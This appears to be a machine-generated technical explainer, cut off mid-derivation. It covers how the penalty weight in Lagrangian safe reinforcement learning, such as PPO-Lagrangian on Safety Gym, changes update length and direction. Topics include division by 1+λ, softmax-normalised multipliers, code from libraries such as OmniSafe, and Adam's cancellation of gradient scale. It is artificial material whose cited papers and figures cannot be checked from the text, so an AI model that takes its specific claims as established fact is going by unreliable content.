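# How weighting safety penalties changes the effective step size of policy optimization

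## Reward, cost and the size of a policy update

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward, which is higher when things are going better. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, so the agent can act differently in the same situation. Training adjusts the network's parameters, a long list of numbers written θ, to increase the total reward.

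Safe reinforcement learning uses a cost, which counts unsafe events, alongside the reward. A common method multiplies the cost by a penalty weight, λ, subtracts the result from the reward, and raises λ while the policy breaks a safety limit. The weight is meant to set how much reward the designer will give up for safety, but a larger λ may also make each policy update larger, as raising the learning rate would.

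### Goals, hazards and a limit of 25

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks, is a standard example. Its simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat floor and has one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. In the task PointGoal1, the robot earns reward for moving towards a goal and for reaching it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. The robot can drive through the circular hazards on the floor, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* charges a cost of 1 for every time step with an unsafe interaction. An episode, meaning one run of the task, lasts 1,000 steps, and the paper sets the cost limit at 25, so the robot may spend on average 2.5 percent of its time in hazards.

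The formal version of such a task is a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible situations (states), the possible actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function and a limit d. Let J_R be the total reward that a policy earns in expectation over an episode, and J_C the total cost. The problem is then:

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

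The limit applies to expected cost, so a policy can exceed it in some episodes and still pass. For example, a policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of five and zero in the other four averages 20, which is within the limit. Many researchers also discount later rewards and costs, counting them for less than earlier ones. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a bound on expected cumulative cost the most widely adopted approach in the field. Their benchmark, *CRAX*, is much faster but in the same tradition, and its threshold for a safe policy is still 25.

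Ray and colleagues object to fixing the penalty by hand because nobody can compute, before training, which penalty will produce which level of safety. Too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, and too severe a one may prevent the agent from learning anything. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) describes a related failure, in which a policy with a heavy safety weight is safe because it never reaches the goal. The paper also shows that, for a rich enough class of policies, fixed weights and constraints describe essentially the same set of best trade-offs. A suitable weight therefore generally exists, but it is hard to find by hand and should be left to an algorithm.

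### The Lagrangian and its two updates

The algorithm starts by folding the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0

The goal of training is to find the policy that maximizes L when λ is set to minimize it. If the policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy is under the limit, the bracket is negative, so L is smallest when λ is zero, which leaves only J_R. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that stay within the limit.

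In practice two updates alternate. The policy update moves θ uphill on L. Since λd does not depend on θ, the uphill direction is g_R − λg_C, where g_R is the direction in parameter space that raises expected reward fastest (the reward gradient) and g_C is its counterpart for cost. The other update moves the penalty weight, which at this point goes by the name of Lagrange multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

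Here η is a learning rate for λ alone. Suppose η is 0.01, the limit is 25 and λ starts at zero. A policy with an average cost of 60 raises λ by 0.35 per round, so λ reaches 7 after 20 rounds. If the cost then drops to 15, λ falls by only 0.1 per round and takes 70 rounds to return to zero. During those rounds the policy is still penalized for its earlier costs, and this lag often makes the cost swing back and forth across the limit. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the manual for a safe reinforcement learning library, the choice of η and the starting λ matters a good deal, because large values can leave the agent with little reward and small ones can leave it over the limit.

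### From advantages to a gradient

The agent has no formula for the world it acts in, so it has to estimate g_R and g_C from experience. Policy gradient methods do this with the advantage, A, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate as the average, over a batch of recorded actions, of

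∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) · A

π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes this action more likely. The advantage is positive for actions that do better than average, which the update makes more likely, and negative for actions that do worse, which it makes less likely. Its size determines how strongly each action affects the gradient, so doubling every advantage in the batch doubles the gradient's length.

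Costs have advantages too, and a positive cost advantage marks an action that was more dangerous than usual. Because the gradient estimate is linear in the advantage, replacing A with A_R − λA_C gives g_R − λg_C. Suppose a detour around a hazard loses a little reward (A_R = −0.5) and avoids a lot of cost (A_C = −3). At λ = 0 the combined advantage is −0.5, so training discourages the detour. At λ = 2 it is −0.5 + 6 = 5.5, so training encourages it. The designer wanted the sign to change, but the weight also has the unintended effect of making the combined advantage eleven times as large in magnitude.

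The simplest update multiplies the gradient g by a constant learning rate α and adds the result to the parameters θ, so Δθ = αg. Most implementations use an optimiser such as Adam, which computes the update from the gradient differently, so the change is no longer αg.

### PPO

A gradient estimate is accurate only near the policy that collected the data. Taking many steps on one batch reduces the need for fresh data, which are hard to collect, but Schulman and colleagues report that doing so with the plain policy gradient often leads to "destructively large policy updates". They proposed proximal policy optimization (PPO) as a remedy, and it has become a standard algorithm in robot control and language model training.

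PPO works in rounds. It runs the current policy to collect a batch, keeps that policy's action probabilities for reference, and then takes several passes of gradient steps over the batch. During those passes it tracks the probability ratio ρ, the new policy's probability of a recorded action divided by the old policy's. For each action it maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A )

where clip holds ρ inside the stated range and ε is a small number, often 0.2. Suppose an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30. The objective grows as that probability rises to 0.36 and then goes flat, so the action exerts no further pull. With a negative advantage the pull ends once the probability has dropped to 0.24. If an action has moved the wrong way, say a good action that has become rarer, the minimum keeps the unclipped term and the gradient that corrects the mistake stays in force.

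Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With ε at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit on the size of the update, it was −0.39, which is worse than random. That average was negative because of a very bad result on one task, HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run.

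Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability beyond the clipping range, but it doesn't bound the change. Actions share parameters, so a gradient step that changes one action's probability also changes the probabilities of others, including actions for which clipping has already removed the incentive. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a tutorial page with reference code, says that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. Its code takes up to 80 gradient steps per batch and stops early if the measured distance between the two policies passes a threshold.

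PPO-Lagrangian combines PPO with the two updates of the Lagrangian and is a baseline in most work on safe reinforcement learning. Ray and colleagues compared it with plain PPO, which ignores cost, on 18 Safety Gym tasks. On average, it finished training with 24 percent of plain PPO's reward and 2.6 percent of plain PPO's excess cost over the limit. The hazards explain some of this large loss of reward, since the fast way to a goal often runs through them, but the figures don't show how much of the loss comes from safety and how much from an awkward training process.

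### Two ways to measure a step

How far did an update move the policy? One answer is the length of the parameter change, ‖Δθ‖. The other is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the action probabilities before and after. In a single state it is

KL = Σ_a π_old(a|s) · log( π_old(a|s) / π_new(a|s) )

and the usual measure averages this over the states that the policy visits. It is zero when nothing has changed. A choice between two actions that goes from even odds to 60:40 has a KL divergence of about 0.02, which is also roughly what Schulman and colleagues measured for PPO's first update on a hopping robot. Both quantities are the effective step size, in two different senses. The learning rate is neither of them. It is one of several things that help to produce them.

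For small steps a formula links the two. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) contains a derivation of it:

KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly a change in each direction of parameter space alters the action probabilities. The KL divergence is roughly quadratic in the step, so doubling a step in the same direction roughly quadruples the divergence. But F is large in some directions and close to zero in others, and it changes during training, so two updates of equal length can have very different effects on the policy's behaviour. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rejects ordinary distance between parameters as a test of whether two policies are close.

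How much a parameter step changes a policy depends on how random the policy already is. A typical robot policy outputs the mean of a bell curve and samples its action from that curve with standard deviation σ. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gives the exact KL divergence for a shift of the mean with σ fixed, which for one action dimension is the squared shift divided by 2σ². Moving the mean by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.02 when σ is 0.5, but 25 times as much, 0.5, when σ is 0.1. Policies usually become less random as they train, so a parameter step that was modest early on can be drastic later. With two discrete actions, the same change in the network's output can instead have less effect when the policy is less random. A change that raises an action's probability from 50 to 60 percent would raise a probability of 99 percent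 to only 99.3 percent, and the KL divergence would be nearly thirty times smaller.

Parameter distance also depends on how the programmer parameterizes the network. *Diverse Exploration via Conjugate Policies for Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) lists this among the shortcomings of plain policy gradients. Suppose a policy computes its mean action as w times some input. Replacing w with 10v leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged, but the gradient with respect to v is ten times as large, and changing v by one unit changes w by ten. One step at the same learning rate therefore shifts the mean action a hundred times as far.

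For these reasons, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015), the forerunner of PPO, limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies rather than the distance between their parameters. Ray and colleagues also tested a Lagrangian version of TRPO. On the six tasks with the Point robot, at the same cost limit of 25, it earned 57 percent of plain PPO's reward, compared with 35 percent for PPO-Lagrangian, and it had less excess cost. This result is only suggestive, because TRPO beat PPO on those tasks even without a constraint, and there were only three runs per task.

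### Direction and distance

An update has a direction and a length, and the trade-off between reward and cost concerns only the direction. At λ = 0 the policy follows the reward gradient, g_R. As λ grows, the direction turns towards −g_C, which lowers cost fastest. Multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so choosing λ sets the relative weight of cost but not the overall scale. That scale still affects the length of each step in plain gradient ascent. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, warn that a large λ can change the parameters too much in one update and destabilise learning, so they divide the objective by 1 + λ to keep the step size consistent.

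Whether λ sets the size of a policy update as well as its direction depends on how the weighted signal is processed before it changes the policy. An optimiser may cancel a change of scale, clipping may limit it, and standardising the advantages may remove it before the gradient is computed. Some of these operations can also change the ratio of reward to cost. The two senses of step size can give different answers for the same run, because updates that move the parameters the same distance can produce different KL divergences.

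This confusion matters most when comparing settings. If a run at λ = 10 ends up safer than a run at λ = 1, the cause may be the heavier penalty, longer steps, or both. *CriticHack* (2026), a comparison of reward signals for robot policies, guards against this by adjusting the learning rate to hit a fixed KL divergence per update, whatever the objective. It also measures how far each final policy moved from its starting point, which rules out distance as the explanation for the differences in outcome. Without such a control, an adaptive λ adds a further complication because it rises while the policy is over the limit. If a larger λ does lengthen the steps, training takes its longest steps during and just after its least safe periods.

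## What a penalty weight does to the gradient, and why implementations divide by one plus the weight

The effect of the penalty weight is easiest to see in plain gradient ascent, where the parameter change is the gradient times a constant: Δθ = α(g_R − λg_C). Doubling the length of the vector in parentheses doubles the length of the step. The vector's length depends on λ and on the angle between the two gradients, and when λ is small, the angle can matter more than λ.

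### The length of the weighted gradient

The squared length of a vector is its dot product with itself. Multiplying out gives

‖g_R − λg_C‖² = ‖g_R‖² + λ²‖g_C‖² − 2λ g_R·g_C

The second term grows with the square of λ and dominates once λ is large. The third depends on the angle φ between the gradients, since g_R·g_C = ‖g_R‖‖g_C‖ cos φ. It shortens the update when the dot product is positive, so that a step towards more reward also increases cost. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a gradient conflict. The name is a little confusing, because the gradients point in roughly the same direction. They conflict because training should follow g_R uphill and g_C downhill.

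Suppose a policy has two parameters, with gradients g_R = (1, 0) and g_C = (0.6, 0.8). Both gradients have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so the angle between them is 53 degrees. A robot whose quickest route runs through some hazards might have gradients like these. The squared length of the combined gradient g_R − λg_C is 1 + λ² − 1.2λ. Its length is 1 at λ = 0, falls to 0.8 at λ = 0.6, then rises to 0.89 at λ = 1 and 8.44 at λ = 9.

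When g_R·g_C is positive, a light penalty shortens the step and only a heavier one lengthens it. The step is shortest at λ = g_R·g_C / ‖g_C‖², where its length is ‖g_R‖ sin φ. When the dot product is zero or negative, the length grows as soon as λ rises above zero. For example, with g_C = (−0.6, 0.8), where reward and safety partly agree, the length is 1.79 at λ = 1 and 9.63 at λ = 9.

When λ is large, the angle between the two gradients hardly affects the length of the combined gradient, which grows by about the length of g_C for each extra unit of λ. The KL divergence is roughly quadratic in the step, so a step 8.44 times as long would make it about 71 times as large if the policy were equally sensitive to every direction in parameter space.

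### How the direction turns

In the example, the weighted gradient is (1 − 0.6λ, −0.8λ). It points along g_R at λ = 0 and turns away from it by 37 degrees at λ = 0.6, 63 degrees at λ = 1 and 121 degrees at λ = 9. As λ grows further, the angle approaches 127 degrees, the direction of −g_C. Between λ = 9 and λ = 99, the direction changes by only 5 degrees while the length grows from 8.44 to 98.4, so raising the penalty weight over that range changes almost only the step size.

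The update's direction determines how a small step affects reward and cost. To first order, each changes by α times the dot product of its own gradient with the update, which here is 1 − 0.6λ for reward and 0.6 − λ for cost. Below λ = 0.6, cost still rises because the penalty is too small to offset the reward gradient's effect on cost. Between 0.6 and 1.67, reward rises and cost falls. Above 1.67, cost falls faster than at lower weights, but reward also falls. At λ = 9, reward falls by 4.4α and cost by 8.4α.

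At λ = 0.6, where the update is shortest, cost doesn't change to first order, because subtracting 0.6g_C removes the part of the reward gradient that lies along the cost gradient and leaves only the part perpendicular to it. Fan and colleagues build an algorithm on this perpendicular part. They add a second component along the cost gradient, whose size is proportional to the distance between the policy's cost and the limit. The result is still g_R at full weight minus some multiple of g_C, but the geometry and the current violation determine that multiple, so it doesn't have to be learned.

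### Dividing by one plus λ

Stooke and colleagues keep the learned multiplier and change the scale. Their policy update follows the gradient of

(J_R − λJ_C) / (1 + λ)

Under plain gradient ascent the parameter change becomes

Δθ = α/(1 + λ) · (g_R − λg_C)

Under plain gradient ascent, dividing the objective by 1 + λ has exactly the same effect as lowering the learning rate from α to α/(1 + λ). With α = 0.01 and λ = 9, the policy moves as if the learning rate were 0.001. The effective learning rate therefore changes whenever λ does. This equivalence does not hold for an optimiser such as Adam.

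There is another way to write the same thing. Let u = λ/(1 + λ). Then 1 − u = 1/(1 + λ), and the divided gradient is

(1 − u) g_R − u g_C

The two weights now add up to one. λ relates to u as odds relate to probability, so a λ of 9 gives a u of 0.9, just as odds of 9 to 1 give a probability of 0.9. Because u can't exceed 1, it also makes it easier to see how much a change in λ matters. Going from 9 to 99 only moves u from 0.9 to 0.99, which fits the small change in the gradient's direction. Stooke and colleagues point out that an algorithm could adjust u directly instead of λ, but they leave that experiment to others.

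The division doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ, because it scales every policy's score by the same factor. Suppose policy A earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 30, and policy B earns 12 at a cost of 15. At λ = 0.5 they score 5 and 4.5, so A is better. Dividing by 1.5 turns the scores into 3.33 and 3, and A is still better. At λ = 1 they score −10 and −3, or −5 and −1.5 after division, and B is better in both cases.

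That argument holds only if λ stays fixed. If λ changes during training, so does the factor 1/(1 + λ), and the policy takes a different path through parameter space. The path may not matter in a long, well-behaved run, but it can in a run of limited length, because the final policy is whatever point the path has reached when training stops.

The division must also cover the whole objective if it is to leave the best policy for a given λ unchanged. Many programs add an entropy bonus, a small reward for random choice of actions, to keep the agent exploring. If the program divides reward and cost by 1 + λ but not the bonus, the bonus counts 1 + λ times as much relative to reward as it did before. At λ = 9 that is a tenfold increase, and the best policy changes. To avoid this, a designer has to divide the bonus as well or leave it out.

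### How steady the divided step is

The division is meant to keep the step size consistent, but in the example it does so only partly:

| λ | Direction turned by | Length | Length after division | Weight left on g_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 37° | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 63° | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 121° | 8.44 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 126° | 98.40 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

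Dividing by 1 + λ prevents the gradient from exploding at large λ. A weighted average of two vectors can't be longer than the longer of them, so the norm of the divided gradient never exceeds the larger of ‖g_R‖ and ‖g_C‖, however large λ gets. This guarantee is useful to a designer worried about a single destructive update.

But the length still varies by more than a factor of two, and the division makes the dip deeper, lowering the shortest update from 0.8 to 0.45. This minimum is at λ = 1, where the two weights are equal and the gradients cancel most. The dip deepens as the gradients become more closely aligned. If g_R and g_C were identical, the divided length would be |1 − λ|/(1 + λ), which is zero at λ = 1. The divisor 1 + λ equals the length of the weighted gradient only when g_C is the exact opposite of g_R and both have length 1. In that case, improving reward also improves safety,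 so a penalty is hardly needed.

Some of this shrinking should happen with any gradient method. At the best policy on the cost limit, no direction raises reward without raising cost, so g_R must be a multiple of g_C. With the right penalty weight, g_R − λg_C is zero and the policy stops moving, so updates should get shorter as the policy approaches that point. Dividing by 1 + λ slows the approach further. If the right weight is 9, the last part is ten times slower than it would be at the same α without the division. The division also shrinks the random error in the gradient estimates by a factor of ten, so the policy fluctuates less around the solution, but the signal-to-noise ratio of each update stays the same.

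The bound is also less helpful when the two gradients have very different lengths. Suppose the cost gradient is ten times as long, (6, 8), because the program measures costs on a larger scale. After dividing by 1 + λ, the combined gradient has length 1 at λ = 0, 4.7 at λ = 1 and 8.9 at λ = 9, so raising the penalty weight still makes the steps much longer.

Dividing by 1 + λ also makes the step length depend on the units of cost. If a designer divides all costs by ten and multiplies λ by ten, λg_C and the trade-off stay the same, and so does the undivided update. The divided update, however, gets shorter. In the example, λ goes from 1 to 10, so the divisor goes from 2 to 11 and the length falls from 0.45 to 0.08. Two programs that use the division and express the same trade-off in different units will therefore train at different speeds. Stooke and colleagues scale costs by a factor of 1/10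 in their experiments. They also propose a separate correction that balances the lengths of the two gradients, which removes much of this dependence on units.

### What the reward gradient gives up

Without the division, each update weights the reward gradient by 1 and the cost gradient by λ. Dividing by 1 + λ changes these weights to 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which keeps the cost weight below 1 but shrinks the reward weight as λ grows. At λ = 9, the reward weight falls from 1 to 0.1 and the cost weight from 9 to 0.9. Their ratio is still 9 to 1, so the trade-off is the same, but the policy learns from its reward at a tenth of the pace.

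This matters most when λ is too high for the policy's current behaviour. In the earlier example, λ took 70 rounds to fall from 7 to zero. The weights on the reward gradient over those rounds add up to about 20, so the 70 rounds of data produce roughly as much reward learning as 20 rounds without a penalty. If the update were not divided by 1 + λ, they would produce the full 70 rounds' worth, along with much larger updates to reduce cost.

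The division also weakens the response to danger. In the example, an undivided update lowers cost by 8.4α at λ = 9 and by 98.4α at λ = 99, while a divided update lowers it by 0.84α and 0.98α. With the division, raising the multiplier elevenfold increases the correction per step by only 17 percent. If a policy stays over its limit for a long time, raising λ further eventually stops speeding its recovery, because the update's direction has already turned as far as it will go and its length can't grow. These first-order figures overstate the benefit of the undivided steps, since a step a hundred times as long may well overshoot or wreck the policy. Even so, a large multiplier is effective in the undivided version partly because it makes the update larger, so a designer who adds the division to existing code should expect to retune the learning rates.

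### Several constraints at once

Each constraint has its own multiplier, so the total penalty weight grows faster when there are several. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained video game characters to reach a goal under as many as five constraints, such as keeping out of lava and keeping a marker in view. They first tried fixed penalty weights. With two constraints, only two of the 49 combinations of weights produced a policy that satisfied the constraints and did the task well. With three constraints, none of the 343 combinations did.

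Adaptive multipliers avoid the search, but a behaviour that takes the agent a long time to discover can drive its multiplier very high in the meantime. Roy and colleagues expect this to produce very large policy updates and unstable learning. Their remedy is to pass the multipliers through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights with a sum of one. Each constraint k has an adjustable number z_k, and its weight is

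λ_k = exp(z_k) / ( exp(a_0) + Σ_j exp(z_j) )

where a_0 is a constant that stands in for the reward. The reward gets whatever weight remains, λ_0 = 1 − Σ_k λ_k. With a single constraint this is the weight u again, for a multiplier of exp(z − a_0). With several, it amounts to dividing the whole objective by one plus the sum of all the multipliers, and the same bound applies: the combined gradient can't be longer than the longest of its parts.

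The exponential in the softmax keeps every weight positive, so each constraint influences the objective even when the policy satisfies it with room to spare. An ordinary multiplier can fall to zero in that case. Roy and colleagues also keep each z_k at or above zero. If a_0 were zero, five constraints would together receive at least five sixths of the total weight, leaving the reward at most one sixth, even for a perfectly safe policy. The softmax therefore allows a narrower range of trade-offs than division by 1 + λ, and how narrow depends on a_0.

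Roy and colleagues tested the normalisation by training an agent for 7.5 million steps under an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, and then for another 2.5 million under a feasible one. Without the softmax, the multiplier kept rising, the errors of the critics (the networks that predict future reward and cost) diverged, and the agent's performance collapsed. The softmax kept both the multiplier and the critics' errors within bounds.

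That is good evidence that normalising can prevent a collapse, but weaker evidence that long steps were the cause. Roy and colleagues tracked the multiplier, the critics' errors, the return and how often the agent was on the ground, but not how far each update moved the policy. They used Adam for all updates, so a larger gradient need not have meant a longer step. The agent also learned with soft actor-critic, which includes an entropy bonus, and a multiplier that grows without limit outweighs that bonus as well as the reward. Each critic predicted the reward or a single cost without the multipliers, so the rising multiplier could disturb the critics only through the policy. Something in the policy did go wrong, but the cause could have been either the size of its updates or the loss of the bonus.

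Normalising also caused a problem for Roy and colleagues. They write that while the agent is still searching for a policy that meets all its constraints, the reward's share leaves "very little to no traction" on the main task. If a_0 is zero and five violated constraints each have z = 3, the reward's weight is about 1 percent. In their experiments, the agent could solve the task under any one of the constraints alone, but under all five it learned to satisfy them and failed the task completely.

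They addressed this by making task success a constraint of its own, requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99 percent of episodes. While the agent falls short, the multiplier for success grows like any other, and the algorithm weights the reward by that multiplier or λ_0, whichever is larger. This version learned the main task fastest and met all the constraints. It works by changing the trade-off between reward and cost during training, whereas plain normalisation leaves their ratio unchanged. A reward with 1 percent of the weight was therefore already about a hundred times weaker than the rest of the objective before normalisation, and undoing the normalisation would have made the steps longer without making the reward any more important.

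### Dividing by the larger of λ and one

A simple alternative is to divide by max(λ, 1), which leaves the objective unchanged until λ exceeds 1. In the two-parameter example, the lengths are then 1, 0.8, 0.89 and 0.94 at λ = 0, 0.6, 1 and 9. The length stays between 0.8 and 1 for every λ, a much narrower range than the 0.45 to 1 under division by 1 + λ. The reward gradient also keeps its full weight until λ exceeds 1.

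The comparison reverses when improving reward also improves safety. With g_C = (−0.6, 0.8), dividing by 1 + λ keeps the length between 0.89 and 1, while dividing by max(λ, 1) lets it rise to 1.79. In the worst case, dividing by max(λ, 1) allows a length of ‖g_R‖ + ‖g_C‖, whereas dividing by 1 + λ never gives a length greater than that of the longer gradient. Gradients tend to conflict near a limit that restricts the policy, so max(λ, 1) should give steadier steps in the part of training where the penalty matters most, although 1 + λ guarantees a tighter upper bound on the length.

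Zheng, Ma and Wang (2022), in *CIM*, used a variant of this rule for a problem with the task reward as the constraint. Their agents explored environments where rewards were very rare, maximizing a bonus for visiting new places subject to the task reward reaching a target. The Lagrangian is the bonus plus λ times the task reward, less a constant. To make learning more stable, they divided the bonus by max(λ, 1) and gave the task reward a fixed weight of 1.

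They describe the result as an equivalent form of the Lagrangian, which is true only when λ is at least 1. At λ = 4, the weights on bonus and task reward go from 1 and 4 to 0.25 and 1, which preserves their ratio. At λ = 0.2, they go from 1 and 0.2 to 1 and 1, so the task reward counts five times as much as the multiplier specifies. Below 1, the multiplier has no effect at all. Dividing both terms by max(λ, 1) would have avoided this. The error may have done little harm in their setting, where more attention to the task reward is rarely a bad thing. In safe reinforcement learning, the same shortcut would fix the weight on cost at 1 even for a policy well within its limit, and the agent would give up reward for more safety than the limit requires.

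### The division in current code

Division by 1 + λ has become routine. In OmniSafe, the function that combines the advantages in PPO-Lagrangian ends with the line

(adv_r - penalty * adv_c) / (1 + penalty)

where the penalty is the current λ. Dividing every advantage divides the gradient by the same amount. For the detour around a hazard, which had a combined advantage of 5.5 at λ = 2, the division brings the figure down to 1.83. The program updates λ first, from the average cost of recent episodes, and then the policy, so a jump in λ changes the scale of the very next policy update.

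The division is easy to overlook because the source file contains two formulas for the policy objective, and the factor 1/(1 + λ) appears only in the one in the notes on the combined advantage. A researcher who reimplements the algorithm from the other formula, in the notes on the update, gets the same trade-off with a different step size.

The documentation of SafePO, another library for safe reinforcement learning, shows the same calculation in two lines of code: one subtracts the weighted cost advantage, and the other divides the result by λ + 1. By default, the multiplier λ starts at 0.001 and has a learning rate of 0.035, so the division has almost no effect at first and gradually matters more if the policy keeps exceeding its limit. A third library, FSRL, offers the division as a setting called "rescaling" and cites Stooke and colleagues for the method.

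Large experiments built on these implementations also divide by 1 + λ. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained 2,480 policies with OmniSafe to map the trade-off between reward and cost on eight tasks. For most runs they fixed λ at one of 25 values between 0.1 and 10. They weighted the gradients by 1 − u and u, and used a factor that gives the two gradients equal length. The division is sensible for such a sweep because it keeps the step size similar across runs. If the gradients met at the angle in the example, the length of the combined gradient without the division would range from 0.94 at λ = 0.1 to 9.43 at λ = 10, and the runs would differ in step size as much as in trade-off. With the division, the length is 0.86 at both ends.

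The sweep still has this problem. At λ = 1, in the middle, the length would be 0.45, about half its value at the ends. The weight on the reward gradient also falls from 0.91 to 0.09 across the sweep, while every run has the same budget of 35 million steps. On PointGoal1, the return was 23.8 with the fixed weight that Spoor and colleagues chose for a cost limit of 25, and 5.8 with the one they chose for a limit of 10. Most of that drop probably reflects the task, since the hazards lie between the robot and its goal. Some could come from slower reward learning under the heavier penalty, and longer training runs would help to separate the two effects.

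The original experiments also don't show how much the division helps, because Stooke and colleagues applied it to every constrained method they tested, including the traditional Lagrangian baseline. This allowed a fair test of their new rule for adjusting λ, which was the point of their paper, but left no run without the division for comparison. The case for dividing by 1 + λ rests mainly on the algebra, which guarantees a bounded gradient and an unchanged optimum at a fixed λ, and on Roy and colleagues' test of the related softmax.

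## How the learning rate and the Adam optimiser respond to the penalty weight

The algebra behind dividing by 1 + λ assumes plain gradient ascent, but most programs that train policies use Adam, the optimiser that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If a heavier penalty makes the gradient ten times as long, the divisor also grows tenfold and the step returns to its old length, but this can take thousands of updates.

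### What Adam does with a constant factor

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The usual decay rates are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m mostly reflects the last 10 steps and v the last 1,000. Both start at zero, which makes them too small early in training. Adam corrects for this by dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t counts the steps so far. With the corrected averages m̂ and v̂, the update is

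Δθ = α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Adam's constant ε prevents division by zero. Its original default is 10⁻⁸, and it is unrelated to the ε in PPO's clipping range.

Multiplying every gradient by a constant c multiplies m̂ by c and v̂ by c², so c cancels in the ratio m̂/√v̂, apart from the effect of ε. A parameter therefore moves by α per step whether its gradient is always 0.001 or always 1,000. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) accordingly gives the size of an Adam step as the learning rate alone.

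A fixed λ therefore mostly changes the direction of an Adam step. In the two-parameter example, where the weighted gradient is (1 − 0.6λ, −0.8λ), a steady, noise-free gradient moves each parameter by exactly α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient component. The step is (α, −α) for any λ between 0 and 1.67, and (−α, −α) above 1.67. Its length is 1.41α in both cases, whereas the plain gradient step is more than nine times as long at λ = 9 as at λ = 1.

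Plain gradient ascent would take a different direction. At λ = 0.1 the weighted gradient is (0.94, −0.08), which comes almost entirely from the reward, and a plain step along it raises cost. Adam moves both parameters by the same amount, and its step lowers cost slightly. The best policy for a given λ is the same for both methods, because the gradient is zero there, but they take different paths to it.

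Real gradients are noisy, which makes the changes of direction less abrupt. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) separates the update into a direction, which comes from the sign of each parameter's gradient, and a magnitude, which depends on the gradient's relative variance. If a gradient has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then m̂ is about μ and v̂ about μ² + σ², so the average step is roughly

α · μ / √(μ² + σ²)

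A heavier penalty can therefore shorten Adam's steps. For example, suppose a parameter's reward gradient has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and its cost gradient has mean 1 and standard deviation 10 because a few unsafe events account for most of the cost. At λ = 0, the average step is 0.71α. At λ = 9, assuming independent noise, the combined gradient has mean −8 and standard deviation 90, and the average step is 0.09α in the opposite direction. Individual steps are longer, about 0.25α, but most of that length comes from noise. Kingma and Ba consider this shrinking desirable because a noisy gradient is a less reliable indication of the right direction.

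### How ε brings the scale back

Dividing the objective by 1 + λ scales every gradient by the same factor as long as λ stays fixed, so Adam cancels nearly all of the scaling. The remaining effect is the same as multiplying ε by 1 + λ. With the original default of 10⁻⁸ and λ = 9, this gives an effective ε of 10⁻⁷, which matters only for extremely small gradients.

Reinforcement learning programs often use a much larger ε. According to Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, 10⁻⁵ is common, and the default in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.trainers.algorithms.configs.utils* is 10⁻⁴. Suppose a parameter's weighted gradient is steady at 10⁻⁴ when λ = 9, so that the division reduces it to 10⁻⁵. The step, as a multiple of the learning rate, is then:

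| ε | Without division | With division by 1 + λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 | 0.09 |

At the largest ε, the division makes the step more than five times shorter, and Adam behaves almost like plain gradient ascent. Larger gradients are less sensitive to ε. In a network with 20,000 parameters and a gradient of length 0.5, a typical element is about 0.0035, so an ε of 10⁻⁵ has little effect. ε is more likely to matter in layers with weak gradients or late in training.

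### When the scale changes during training

The cancellation also requires c to be the same at every step. *Unit Scaling* (Blake, Orr and Luschi, 2023) can rescale gradients to suit 8-bit and 16-bit number formats because its scaling factors are fixed. An adaptive λ changes during training, and m responds to a change about a hundred times faster than v does, so the cancellation is incomplete until v catches up.

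Ellis and colleagues analyse the simplest case. A gradient has been constant for a long time and is then suddenly k times as large. With ε at zero, the update after n further steps, as a multiple of the learning rate, is

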